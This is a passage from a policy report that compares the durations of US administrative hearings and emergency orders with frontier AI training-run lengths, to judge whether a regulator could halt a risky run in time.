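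Contested hearings, in which someone such as a local group challenges an application, have been hard to finish within limits like these. The NRC acknowledged in March 2026 that its past hearings had run well beyond 12 to 18 months. The evidence stage alone had lasted nine months or longer, according to the investor newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026). On November 3, 2026, the NRC published a new rule with the goal of resolving most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026), which reprints the agency's announcement. The rule covers only hearing opportunities that open at least 30 days after publication, so the NRC has not yet had time to complete a case under it.

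The FTC and the SEC mostly use their in-house hearings to deal with conduct that has already happened. Intuit was under no order during the FTC's 22-month case against it. The case that became *SEC v. Jarkesy* took far longer. The SEC opened proceedings against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, in March 2013, and its own judge ruled against him in October 2014, but the commissioners did not issue their decision until September 2020. Both cases are famous because they reached the appeals courts, so they may not be typical.

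The cases most like a halt after release come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must offer a hearing before it withdraws an approved drug over the manufacturer's objection. On October 31, 2000, the FDA proposed to withdraw enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to poultry, because it was producing resistant bacteria that could infect people. Another manufacturer gave up its similar drug, but Bayer, which made enrofloxacin, contested the proposal. The FDA did not formally grant the hearing until February 2002. The judge ruled against the drug in March 2004, and the Commissioner agreed in July 2005, 1,730 days after the proposal. Bayer could sell the drug throughout, and no later order could undo the resistance that developed during that time.

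In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on the condition that the manufacturer confirm its benefit in a further trial. The trial failed to confirm it, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal on October 5, 2020. The hearing began two years later, on October 17, 2022, and lasted three days. The FDA withdrew the approval on April 6, 2023, and doctors could prescribe Makena until then. The main question was whether the evidence still supported the drug, and both sides already had the trial results when the case began.

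The table puts these proceedings together. The FERC and NRC rows give official targets, while the others give actual durations.

| Proceeding | Start | End | Days | Did the activity continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA, all cases decided in 2012 (average) | Show-cause order or immediate suspension | Administrator's final decision | 366 | Yes after a show-cause order, no after a suspension |
| DEA, immediate suspensions decided in 2012 (average) | Suspension | Administrator's final decision | 459 | No, unless a court or the agency lifted the suspension |
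| DEA, Morris & Dickson | Orders of May 2, 2018 | Publication of the decision, May 30, 2023 | 1,854 | Yes, apart from 16 days at most |
| FERC standard timetables | Chief judge names the judge | Judge's initial decision | 207, 329 or 441 | Usually, with refunds possible in rate cases |
| NRC, new reactor (2025 order) | First required step | Final decision | About 550 at most | No, the applicant has to wait |
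| NRC, contested hearing (2026 rule) | Start of the hearing process | End of the proceeding | About 365, or 180 for the simplest | No for a new reactor |
| FTC, Intuit | Complaint, March 2022 | Commission's decision, January 2024 | About 660 | Yes, no order was in force |
| SEC, Jarkesy | Start of proceedings, March 2013 | Commission's decision, September 2020 | About 2,720 | Yes, the industry ban came with the decision |
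| FDA, enrofloxacin | Proposal to withdraw, October 31, 2000 | Commissioner's decision, July 27, 2005 | 1,730 | Yes |
| FDA, Makena | Proposal to withdraw, October 5, 2020 | Final decision, April 6, 2023 | 913 | Yes |

Even the shortest period, the six months that the NRC allows for its simplest cases, is four times the 45 days in the example. The agency wouldn't always need to wait for the final decision, since a legislature could make a halt binding as soon as the judge ruled. But FERC's quickest standard hearing takes 207 days to reach the judge's ruling, and the judge would not hear the first witness until day 137.

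The last column matters as much as the number of days. The reactor applicant has to wait for permission, so the reactor poses no danger during a slow hearing. The FDA had to prove its case while the product stayed on sale. An AI law could make developers wait or let them continue during the hearing, depending on whether it required a licence before training.

### Where the time goes

The hearing itself is rarely the slow part. Morris & Dickson's took four days out of more than five years, and Makena's took three.

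Preparation takes much of the time. Before a DEA hearing, each side must set out the issues it will argue and name its witnesses and documents, and the judge then holds a conference with both. The Inspector General found that this stage averaged 120 to 219 days, depending on which of four judges handled the case. About two-thirds of each standard FERC timetable passes before the hearing opens. Kreitner explains that parties choose the longer timetables because they allow more discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. In an AI case, the developer would probably want the agency's test questions and raw results, and the agency would want access to the model and its training records. The agency would have good reason to resist because leaked questions would make its test useless, as would the developer, whose leaked records could help a competitor.

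Expert evidence also takes time, but it can expose serious mistakes. The DEA used a standard statistical test to find Morris & Dickson's unusually large orders. The test flags an order if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than three times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The agency mistakenly measured from the median, so its original order counted too many shipments as suspicious. The company's expert found the error, and the DEA's statistician corrected it before the judge. The company still lost because the other evidence against it was strong. An AI developer might have a better chance if a halt order depended on one test score and its engineers found a similar mistake. This is a good reason to let the developer's experts see the calculations within the first few days, even if the full hearing comes much later.

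After the hearing, the parties file written arguments and the judge writes a decision. This took one DEA judge 43 days on average and another 302. The inspectors attributed the difference largely to how the judges managed their cases, since no rule set a deadline. At the fastest judge's pace, cases would have taken about 196 days to go from the hearing request to the Administrator, compared with about 568 at the slowest judge's pace.

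The second decision-maker then starts almost from the beginning. At the DEA, a legal adviser read the whole file and drafted a decision for the Administrator to review. From October 2010 to the end of 2012, the adviser spent an average of 126 days on each show-cause case and the Administrator 36. For immediate suspensions, the adviser averaged 65 days and the Administrator 110. Her average would have been 63 days without three suspension cases that each waited more than ten months for her. One official with many other duties can hold up a case for months. The head of an AI agency would have the same problem in a crisis, when several urgent matters are likely to arrive together.

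Some delays come from outside the agency. Morris & Dickson's lawsuit delayed its hearing by six months, even though the court found that it had no power to hear the claim. The company based its objection on *Lucia*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court held that the SEC had appointed its judges improperly. A new AI agency would face similar constitutional challenges from its first case, and a developer could gain months by bringing one, even if it lost. In the example, a court stay of the agency's case would only have to last 45 days.

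The parties also cause delay by asking for more time. In one DEA case that lasted over four years, the registrant asked for 19 extensions and got all of them. A company that can keep trading while it waits has little reason to hurry, but registrants also asked for at least one extension in 28 of the 41 suspension cases, although most had lost the right to handle controlled drugs and had good reason to want a quick decision. Preparing a defence evidently takes longer than the standard deadlines allow. A developer under a halt order might also need extra time, so a law that promised a hearing within days should let the developer postpone it.

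A shortage of judges can stop hearings entirely. The DEA had three administrative law judges in January 2025 and none by August 1, according to Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues' *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (2025). When the last one, Chief Judge John Mulrooney, retired, he postponed every hearing indefinitely, including those for people under immediate suspension, who could not handle controlled drugs while they waited. The DEA had a chief judge again by June 2026, according to Filter's *DEA Judge Sets Schedule for New Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (2026).

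An AI agency would have far fewer cases than the DEA, which opened 91 in 2012, so a long queue is unlikely. It could also run several steps at once. The NRC used to wait for its technical staff to finish their review before it held a contested hearing. Under the new rule, the hearing starts as soon as practicable after the agency accepts that there is an issue to dispute. An AI agency could likewise appoint a judge and agree on confidentiality terms before a training run began, then test the model and exchange evidence at the same time. The argument over what the tests mean would be much harder to speed up.

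### What the records leave out

The Inspector General's averages cover only cases that ended in a final decision. The DEA opened 505 cases from 2008 through 2012 and issued 178 final decisions. Some of those decisions concerned orders from earlier years, so the figures don't give a settlement rate, but many cases clearly ended in some other way, often by agreement. A developer that accepted a pause after a week of talks would not appear in these averages, so they are a better guide to what happens when a developer refuses.

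These figures may still be too low for a company of that size. The DEA told the inspectors that cases against large distributors were more complicated and took longer to litigate than cases against individual clinics. Large companies hold several registrations, and the agency often adds new orders as it learns more, which delays the first order when the judge combines them. There are very few examples, however. The three distributors bigger than Morris & Dickson settled similar federal claims, and Goodman and Mustian describe Morris & Dickson as the only distributor willing to fight the DEA's accusations before the agency's own judge.

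Averages also don't show how long the quickest cases took. The inspectors did not publish medians, and they noted that a few cases lasting several years had raised the figures for immediate suspensions. A typical case may have been somewhat shorter than 459 days. But it could not have finished before a training run with 45 days left unless the Administrator's office had also worked several times faster.

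No agency has taken a frontier AI case through formal adjudication, so every estimate for one depends on comparison with cases about drugs, reactors or electricity rates, where the facts changed slowly. When DEA Administrator Anne Milgram revoked Morris & Dickson's registrations in 2023, she relied on a record that had closed in 2019. She refused to reopen it because companies could otherwise delay a decision forever by offering new evidence. That reasoning works when the question is whether a company broke the rules several years ago, but not when it is whether a model still in training is dangerous.

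## Hearings held under short legal deadlines

Some hearings have to finish within weeks. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, airlines and repair shops, revokes a licence in an emergency, the holder can get a full hearing within 30 days and a final decision within 60. Congress has also set short deadlines for cases involving unsafe food, weak banks and hazardous pesticides. In most of these schemes the order takes effect first, and the deadline limits how long the company waits for a hearing. One part of pesticide law requires the hearing before the order takes effect, and two cases under it in the 1970s took 60 and 148 days. Both took longer than the 45 days left in the example of the 90-day training run when the agency proposes a halt.

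### Emergency aviation orders

Appeals against FAA orders go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency with its own administrative law judges. Under eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*, a licence holder has two days to challenge the FAA's finding of an emergency, and a judge must rule on the challenge without a hearing, within five days of receiving it. The judge assumes that the FAA's allegations are true and considers whether safety would probably suffer if the order waited for the appeal, though both sides may submit evidence about the urgency. A holder who wins the challenge gets the licence back until the appeal ends.

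The appeal moves almost as fast. The FAA files its complaint within three days and the holder answers within five. The judge announces the decision aloud at the end of the hearing, whereas DEA judges took between 43 and 302 days on average to issue theirs. Either side then has two days to appeal to the Board, which must finish within 60 days of the original appeal, according to NTSB's *General Standing Order Applicable to All Cases Before Tribunal* (2026). The holder can waive this timetable to get more time to prepare, but the licence stays revoked in the meantime.

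AeroBearings, a Texas company that repaired turbine engine bearings, went through the whole process in 2018. AIN's *ARSA Challenges NTSB Repair Station Revocation Order* (2018) reports that the FAA announced the revocation on March 6, a judge reduced it to a suspension until the company complied with the FAA's requirements, and the Board restored the revocation on May 11, 66 days after the announcement. But AVM Magazine reported that the FAA had begun investigating in 2016, after two customer complaints. Fourteen months after the Board's ruling, the D.C. Circuit threw out the sanction and sent the case back in *Kornitzky Group, LLC v. Elwell* (2019). By the time a frontier developer won such an appeal, a competitor would long since have overtaken it.

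The legal deadline accounts for much of the speed, because the same tribunal can be very slow without one. A pilot named Hardwick appealed an ordinary 150-day suspension in May 2020, got a hearing in October 2022, and received a final decision in February 2025 (Counsel Stack, 2026). In cases like his, the suspension normally doesn't take effect until the appeal is decided.

The FAA also uses the word "emergency" loosely. *A Support Network Like No Other* (2025), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, describes a pilot who received an emergency revocation in March 2025 over a flight more than two and a half years earlier, though he had since flown 162 legs without incident. In February 2026 the FAA (2026) revoked the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Houston charter operator, over training records that managers had allegedly falsified between 2019 and 2024. In cases like these, the FAA could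 build its case before issuing the order that started the legal deadline. The AI agency in the example learns of the danger on day 45, so it doesn't have that extra time to prepare.

### Unsafe food and weak banks

The FDA may stop a food facility's sales by suspending its registration if the food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The statute's text on govinfo requires the agency to offer an informal hearing within two business days of the order. The FDA first used this power in November 2012, against the nut butter producer Sunland. O'Halloran (2012) reported that contaminated products had sickened 41 people in 20 states and that eleven lots had tested positive for Salmonella since June 2009. According to FDA Law Blog's *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility’s Registration* (2012), bacteria from at least one distributed batch had a genetic pattern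 indistinguishable from that of the outbreak strain. A two-day deadline is realistic when the evidence is that clear. Sunland settled in December 2012.

If a company refuses to recall a dangerous food product, the FDA can order it to stop distribution at once. The agency must then offer an informal hearing within two days, before it can order a recall. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* explains that the hearing protects the company's due process rights. The FDA's first mandatory recall order, in April 2018, concerned Salmonella in herbal products from Triangle Pharmanaturals. The company had not responded to the agency's earlier demands, so the process took only days. An AI agency could likewise pause a training run first, then hear from the developer before deciding whether to order the weights deleted.

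The FDA can also detain a suspect shipment. If the owner appeals, the agency must offer an informal hearing and confirm or end the detention within five calendar days, according to a rule from the U.S. Government Publishing Office. If the agency misses the deadline, the detention ends automatically. This protects the owner well, but a similar provision in an AI law would let a training run restart because an official missed a deadline.

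In banking, a federal court provides the quick check on a regulator's temporary order. Under the statute reproduced by CustomsMobile, a regulator must hold a hearing before issuing an ordinary order to stop an unsafe practice, unless the bank consents, and the order takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. If the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, drain its assets or harm its depositors before the main case ends, the regulator can issue a temporary order that binds the bank immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal judge to lift the order, and a parallel statute for farm lenders, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, sets the same limit. Hatfield's *Memorandum and Order* describes a case in which the FDIC issued a temporary order on May 28, 1986, and the recipients sued on June 13. The 90-day timetable that the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*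 comes from the same banking statute.

### Pesticide hearings before and after a suspension

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must offer a formal hearing before it permanently cancels a pesticide's registration. Because that can take a year or two, the EPA may suspend sales in the meantime. Before an ordinary suspension, the statute, as published on govinfo, requires the agency to notify the manufacturer and offer an expedited hearing. According to a Department of Justice brief, requesting that hearing keeps the suspension from taking effect.

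This is formal adjudication on a very short timetable. OpenJurist's *7 USC 136d* requires the hearing to start within five days of the request and to follow the Administrative Procedure Act's formal rules, although the presiding officer need not be an administrative law judge. Under eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings*, that officer has ten days after the evidence closes to make a recommendation, and the agency's appeals board has seven more to decide. The current rule does not limit how long the evidence may take. In 1975 the limit was 40 hearing days, according to EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk*.

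The faster of the two 1970s cases concerned aldrin and dieldrin, insecticides that Shell made mainly for use on corn. According to Leventhal (1975) in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the EPA gave notice on August 2, 1974, the hearing ran from August 14 to September 12, and the EPA Administrator suspended the products on October 1. Environmental Law Reporter's *Aldrin/Dieldrin Suspension Upheld* (1974) noted that Judge Herbert Perlman had written his 109-page recommendation in eight days.

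That took 60 days, but Perlman had already spent a year hearing the cancellation case against the same chemicals. Environmentalists had first asked for a suspension in December 1970. The timing of the harm also helped, because Shell was preparing to produce for the 1975 season and the order came before spring planting. The EPA let dealers sell only stock made before August 2, so Shell gained little from manufacturing during the hearing. An AI law could copy this by making any eventual ban cover all training since the notice. The developer could keep training, but might never be able to release the resulting model. This would not reduce the risk of the model being stolen.

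The second case, on heptachlor and chlordane, took 148 days under the same procedure. Leventhal (1976), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, records that notice came on July 29, 1975, and that the evidence stayed open from August 12 to December 4. Perlman again presided but recommended against suspension because he was unwilling to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Administrator reversed him on December 24, reasoning that the law required only a probable showing. In both cases, the final order came about three weeks after the evidence closed, so the difference in total time came from how long the experts argued.

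In an emergency, the EPA can suspend a product first and hold the expedited hearing afterwards. It used this power for the first time in almost 40 years on August 2, 2024, when it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions (Federal Register, 2024). A study had found thyroid changes in fetal rats at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, a tenth of the dose that had no thyroid effect on their mothers. The EPA estimated that some workers received up to 2.42 milligrams. AMVAC, the only manufacturer, had already promised to stop selling DCPA, but the agency could not enforce the promise, and farmers still had stocks. An AI agency would have the same difficulty enforcing a developer's voluntary promise not to release a model.

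Any DCPA hearing had to start within five days of a request and could consider only whether there was an imminent hazard. The suspension would have lapsed after 90 days unless the EPA started cancellation proceedings. The EPA did not have to start them because AMVAC told the agency on August 19 that it would voluntarily cancel its remaining products (EPA, 2024). The dispute ended 17 days after the order, but the agency had demanded the study in 2013 and did not receive it until August 2022.

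The order also explains how courts decide which procedure the EPA may use. An ordinary suspension requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation takes, and an emergency suspension requires the same likelihood during the "three or four months" that an ordinary suspension hearing would take. This test closely resembles the timing condition for an AI halt, which compares the length of the procedure with the time left before the harm. By the same estimate, courts expect even an expedited hearing to last through most or all of a 90-day run.

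### Waiting periods and written hearings

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then usually wait 30 days while the agencies investigate. If either agency asks for more documents, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply them, which gives the companies a reason to answer quickly. An agency that wants to block the deal for longer must normally persuade a court. The supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons announced their merger in October 2022, and a federal judge blocked it in December 2024. The companies stayed separate for those 26 months, so the harm the FTC feared from the merger did not occur in that time.

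In the AI example, a 30-day wait after training would delay release until day 120, giving the agency 75 days from its discovery on day 45. That is enough for a hearing as fast as the one on aldrin, but only half the time needed for the one on heptachlor. The developer could also still use the model internally during the wait. A waiting period before training would prevent every later danger while it lasted, but the agency would have no model to test. It would have to judge the plan from the developer's security measures and the abilities of its earlier models.

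An agency can hold a hearing entirely in writing, without live witnesses or a trial. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this when it revoked the authorisation of China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, to carry calls and data in the United States. The FCC issued a show-cause order in April 2020, opened revocation proceedings that December and revoked the authorisation on October 26, 2021, giving the company 60 days to stop service. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the written hearing was enough, because the company had not shown that live testimony was needed to settle the important facts.

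Even so, the case took 550 days from the show-cause order to the revocation, and the company kept operating throughout. The FCC saved time by using a written procedure instead of a trial, but no statute required it to decide by a fixed date. For AI, the ruling is more useful as evidence that an agency can judge a future security risk without live witnesses. An agency regulating AI would still need a deadline for its decision or a standstill on training during the case. A developer might also have a better argument for live questioning if its engineers and the government's evaluators disagreed about how a test was run.

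The table compares the main procedures.

| Procedure | What comes first | Legal deadline | Time taken in a real case | Question decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency aviation order | Order | Ruling on the emergency in 5 days, hearing in 30, final decision in 60 | AeroBearings: 66 days from announcement to Board decision | Did the holder break the rules, and does that justify the penalty? |
| Food facility suspension | Order | Hearing within 2 business days | Sunland: settlement the following month | Could the food probably cause serious illness or death? |
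| Mandatory food recall | Order to stop distribution, then the hearing, then the recall | Hearing within 2 days | Triangle Pharmanaturals: days | Should the company have to recall the product? |
| Temporary bank order | Order | 10 days to ask a court to lift it | FDIC order of 1986: lawsuit 16 days later | Would waiting endanger the bank or its depositors? |
| Ordinary pesticide suspension | Hearing | Start within 5 days of a request, decision about 17 days after the evidence closes | 60 days for aldrin and dieldrin, 148 for heptachlor and chlordane | Is serious harm likely before cancellation? |
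| Emergency pesticide suspension | Order | Same as for an ordinary suspension | DCPA: manufacturer gave in after 17 days | Is serious harm likely before cancellation? |
| Merger waiting period | Standstill | Usually 30 days, longer if the agency wants documents | Kroger and Albertsons: 26 months from announcement to injunction | Should the government try to block the deal? |
| Written FCC hearing | Hearing | None | China Telecom Americas: 550 days | Does the company's access threaten national security? |

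### Whether a frontier model meets the conditions for speed

A narrow question shortens a case more than anything else. The aldrin hearing considered only cancer in humans, while the cancellation case covered the wider environment as well. The aviation judge can rule in five days because nobody has to prove the allegations at that stage. Congress could write a similarly narrow question for AI, such as whether a model exceeded a stated score on a named test. A hearing on whether a model was "dangerous" would cover all of its uses and safeguards and could easily last months.

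Agreed technical standards also help, and frontier AI has few of them. Two teams testing the same model may get different results, whereas any competent laboratory can compare two strains of Salmonella. The pesticide cases show that a law can still allow a decision when experts disagree. Both manufacturers argued that tumours in mice were poor evidence of cancer in people. The court held that respectable scientific support was enough for a suspension and that the manufacturer had the burden of proving safety. An AI law could adopt the same standard, which would make the result easier to defend, but the experts could still take 16 weeks to give evidence, as they did on heptachlor.

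The agencies also had much of the evidence before the deadlines began to run. Bank examiners already see a bank's accounts, and the EPA had been studying aldrin for years. With a frontier training run, the developer holds the weights, the training records and most of the test results, and the model's abilities may have appeared only a week before the hearing. The agency could be ready only if the law required the developer to give it access from the start of the run. That requirement would need a strong penalty, because companies can be very late in handing over evidence. The DCPA study was due in January 2016, according to the EPA (2024), and arrived more than six years late.

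A fast hearing also needs judges who are available immediately. The NTSB has them, but its *Suspension of Virtual Hearings and Scheduling of Hearings in Non-Emergency Cases* shows how easily a small tribunal can become overloaded. In spring 2025, the NTSB received 24 emergency appeals in less than six weeks while it was losing more than half of its support staff, and it stopped scheduling hearings in all other cases. That October, Couch (2025), in *Notice of Unavailability*, postponed even the emergency hearings because a government shutdown, which lasted 43 days, had put every judge on leave. If an AI law required a hearing before an order, a shutdown that long would use up nearly all of the time left in the example, but if the order came first, the developer would bear the delay.

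No comparable tribunal exists for frontier models. Congress could create one or assign the work to existing judges, who would need technical advisers and security clearances before the first case. The judges would probably have too few emergency cases to keep them busy, so they would also need other work.

The last condition is that the full case can be decided later. A training run meets this condition because the developer can resume it if it wins, but a model whose weights are already public does not. Even a temporary halt to training may become permanent in practice. AMVAC gave up DCPA before any full hearing, and a developer that expected to lose its lead during the halt might likewise abandon a run it could have defended.

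## How long training runs last and how soon models reach users

The largest training runs whose length is known took about three months. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, lists six language models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit of training computation. The earliest is OpenAI's GPT-4, the latest is xAI's Grok 3, and all six trained for 89 to 104 days. The 90-day run in the example is typical of the biggest runs up to early 2025. The leading companies have disclosed very little since then, while some smaller developers have reported much shorter runs.

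### What Epoch AI has measured

The table gives a selection from Epoch's list.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
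| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | LG | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines training time as elapsed clock time and records it only where someone has reported it. GPU-hours measure total chip use, so 1,000 chips running for one day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Dividing GPU-hours by the number of chips gives the duration. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that took about 161,000 GPU-hours on 320 chips, which is about 503 hours, or 21 days.

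The evidence is often weaker for the largest models. Epoch AI warns that some entries in its database rely on partial hardware information or leaked sources, and that developers sometimes disclose only that training took "months". OpenAI never published the length of GPT-4's run, so the figure of 95 days could easily be wrong by a week or more.

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast training runs are getting longer. Among notable models of all kinds since 2010, excluding those that adapt an existing model, run length has grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Epoch AI later looked only at frontier language models, which it defined as those among the five largest by compute when they were released. It fitted a line to the logarithm of run length for the 38 released since 2020 with a known or estimated duration, and found that run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90%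 confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5 based on random resamples of the data. At that rate, run length doubles about every two years.

The largest runs do not show this growth. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for five days less, because xAI had more and faster chips. If duration had grown by 1.4 times a year between the two models, Grok 3 would have trained for about six months. Six models are too few to disprove the trend, but a legislature would be taking a risk if it expected longer runs to give regulators more time.

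### The longest run worth starting

A developer can improve a model by training it for longer, but a rival who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Beyond a certain length, the later run overtakes the earlier one. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget starts at time *S* and must finish by time *T*. If the useful training that a dollar buys each month grows at a constant rate *g*, the total work done by the deadline is proportional to:

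*e*^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Waiting increases the first factor, the speed of training, but reduces the second, the time left. The two effects balance when *g* × (*T* − *S*) = 1, so the best length for a run is 1/*g*, which is shorter when the field improves faster.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth rates of 0.281 a year for chips and 0.541 for algorithms. These add up to 0.822, which gives a limit on training runs of 1/0.822 years, or 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's 2025 update estimates that chips improve by 1.35 times a year per dollar and algorithms by three times, equivalent to growth rates of 0.300 and 1.099. The best length is therefore 1/1.399 years, or 8.6 months. Most of the drop comes from the higher estimate for algorithms, which was previously 1.72 times a year and based on image-recognition research. The estimate for chips was already 1.32 times a year.

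The next table applies the 2025 rates to a developer with a deadline 18 months away. One unit of work is what the developer could do in a month with the chips its budget would buy today.

| Wait before starting | Length of run | Speed compared with today | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 1.00 | 18.0 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.01 | 24.1 |
| 9 months | 9 months | 2.85 | 25.7 |
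| 12 months | 6 months | 4.05 | 24.3 |
| 15 months | 3 months | 5.75 | 17.2 |

An 18-month run that starts today achieves hardly more than a three-month run that starts 15 months later. But runs of six, nine and twelve months differ little in what they achieve. A developer that wants to release early can cut a nine-month run to six without falling far behind, so the calculation gives a rough maximum length for a run but no minimum.

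Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the maximum length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress ranges from two to six times a year. On current trends, frontier runs would reach the maximum around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer's budget grows and it adds new chips during the run but keeps its original training method. With the 2022 growth rates, the maximum in that case is 10.2 months.

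If progress in algorithms speeds up, for instance because AI does more of the research, runs should become shorter. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the same formula would give 4.6 months. Some recent gains have been faster. In September, the AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation. DeepSeek had released that model less than five months earlier. This shows how quickly a run that starts later can catch up, although one company's improvement over one rival doesn't establish the pace of the whole field.

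The main objection to the theory is that developers do not seem to plan this way. In a sample of 95 past runs, the average run used chips that had been on the market for about two and a half years and cost roughly twice as much per unit of computation as the best available. New chips also come out only every year or two, so waiting three months often gains nothing. And a developer can reuse its chips after the run, but under the theory their whole cost counts toward one model. Critics who examined this sample concluded that the theory was very probably wrong about how developers choose, although its limits on run length were still plausible. The longest run they found lasted six months.

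Epoch replied that the argument still gives a good upper limit of around a year, but agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. That explanation fits the 90-day runs better than the theory does. Under the theory, a developer that trains for three months does about a third less work than it could have done by its deadline, and it would accept that only if it valued speed for other reasons.

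Some runs have exceeded the newer limit. Epoch lists the training run for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*, at 296 days. Its engineers kept changing the system as it trained, and when they later retrained it from scratch with the final design, they needed only about a fifth of the computation. This is an example of the overtaking effect, and a reason to doubt that many developers will plan a run of a year or more.

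### Run lengths disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Recent disclosures come mostly from developers outside the leading companies. In June 2026 Microsoft described a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Microsoft considers it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the pre-training run's overhead as 51 hours and its "goodput", the ideal training time divided by the actual time, as 90%. If 51 hours is a tenth of the total, the run took about 510 hours, or 21 days, on roughly 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Later stages of training took additional time.

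At the other extreme, LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days to train, though it used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's computation. The length of a run depends heavily on how many chips the developer has, so it is a poor guide to how capable or dangerous the model will be. A rule that applied only to long runs would cover some less capable models and miss powerful ones that companies with large clusters can train quickly.

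A developer may also be able to shorten a run already under way. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips partway through, with some effort. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent their chips have a strong incentive to train briefly on very many of them. A company that received notice of a proposed halt order on day 45 might therefore rent more chips and finish before day 90. Nobody has reported doing this, and a run already using most of its owner's chips would be hard to speed up at short notice. Still, an agency would be unwise to plan a hearing around the end date, because the developer partly controls it.

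### What a single duration leaves out

Most published training durations cover pre-training or do not specify the stages. The most detailed recent account of the later stages comes from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which released six models in November 2026. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), post-training of the largest model took 13.3 days. This included 8.6 days of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and a program scores the results.

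Those 13.3 days understate the calendar time because the K2 Team left out the gaps between stages, when engineers prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips. The team also trained five specialist versions of the model at the same time, for skills such as search and scientific reasoning, and counted only the longest sequence. Merging the specialists into one model then took a few minutes. Microsoft likewise trained three specialists, for science and mathematics, for coding, and for helpfulness and safety, before combining them. An agency that tested only one specialist might underestimate the final model, and developers could combine the specialists' skills very quickly.

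The K2 records also show that developers routinely stop and restart training. The team saved a copy of the model about every 250 training steps. When the error measure jumped, the team usually resumed from the latest copy, but on 40 occasions in pre-training it went back further. In one difficult stretch, it resumed from the same copy more than 40 times. Engineers could resume a halted run from a saved copy too.

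Companies also build several products from one pre-training run. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, then used reinforcement learning on the same base to make R1, which it released 25 days later. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1's gain equaled almost six months of progress at the frontier. DeepSeek used the same base again for further versions in March and May 2025. An agency that cleared V3 when pre-training ended would have had to conduct another review within a month.

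Some developers avoid a long training run by continuing to train existing models. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters described a family of models that it made this way, using no more than 368 chips at any stage. A law limited to training from scratch would not cover such models, but extending it to every round of extra training would also cover thousands of harmless ones.

Developers also spend most of their research computing on experiments and smaller trial models rather than the final run, as Epoch AI found when it compared the costs at two Chinese companies. K2's developers, for instance, chose their data and settings by extrapolating from small models. Such trials could give an agency early evidence if the law let it see the results.

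Secrecy makes these timelines harder to track at the companies where they matter most. Epoch's table gives no duration for any OpenAI language model after GPT-4, or for any Anthropic model. The run lengths of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are not public, and the three-month figure may no longer apply to them. An outside agency would not know how far along a run was unless the developer had to report its start date.

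### Abilities that appear before the last step

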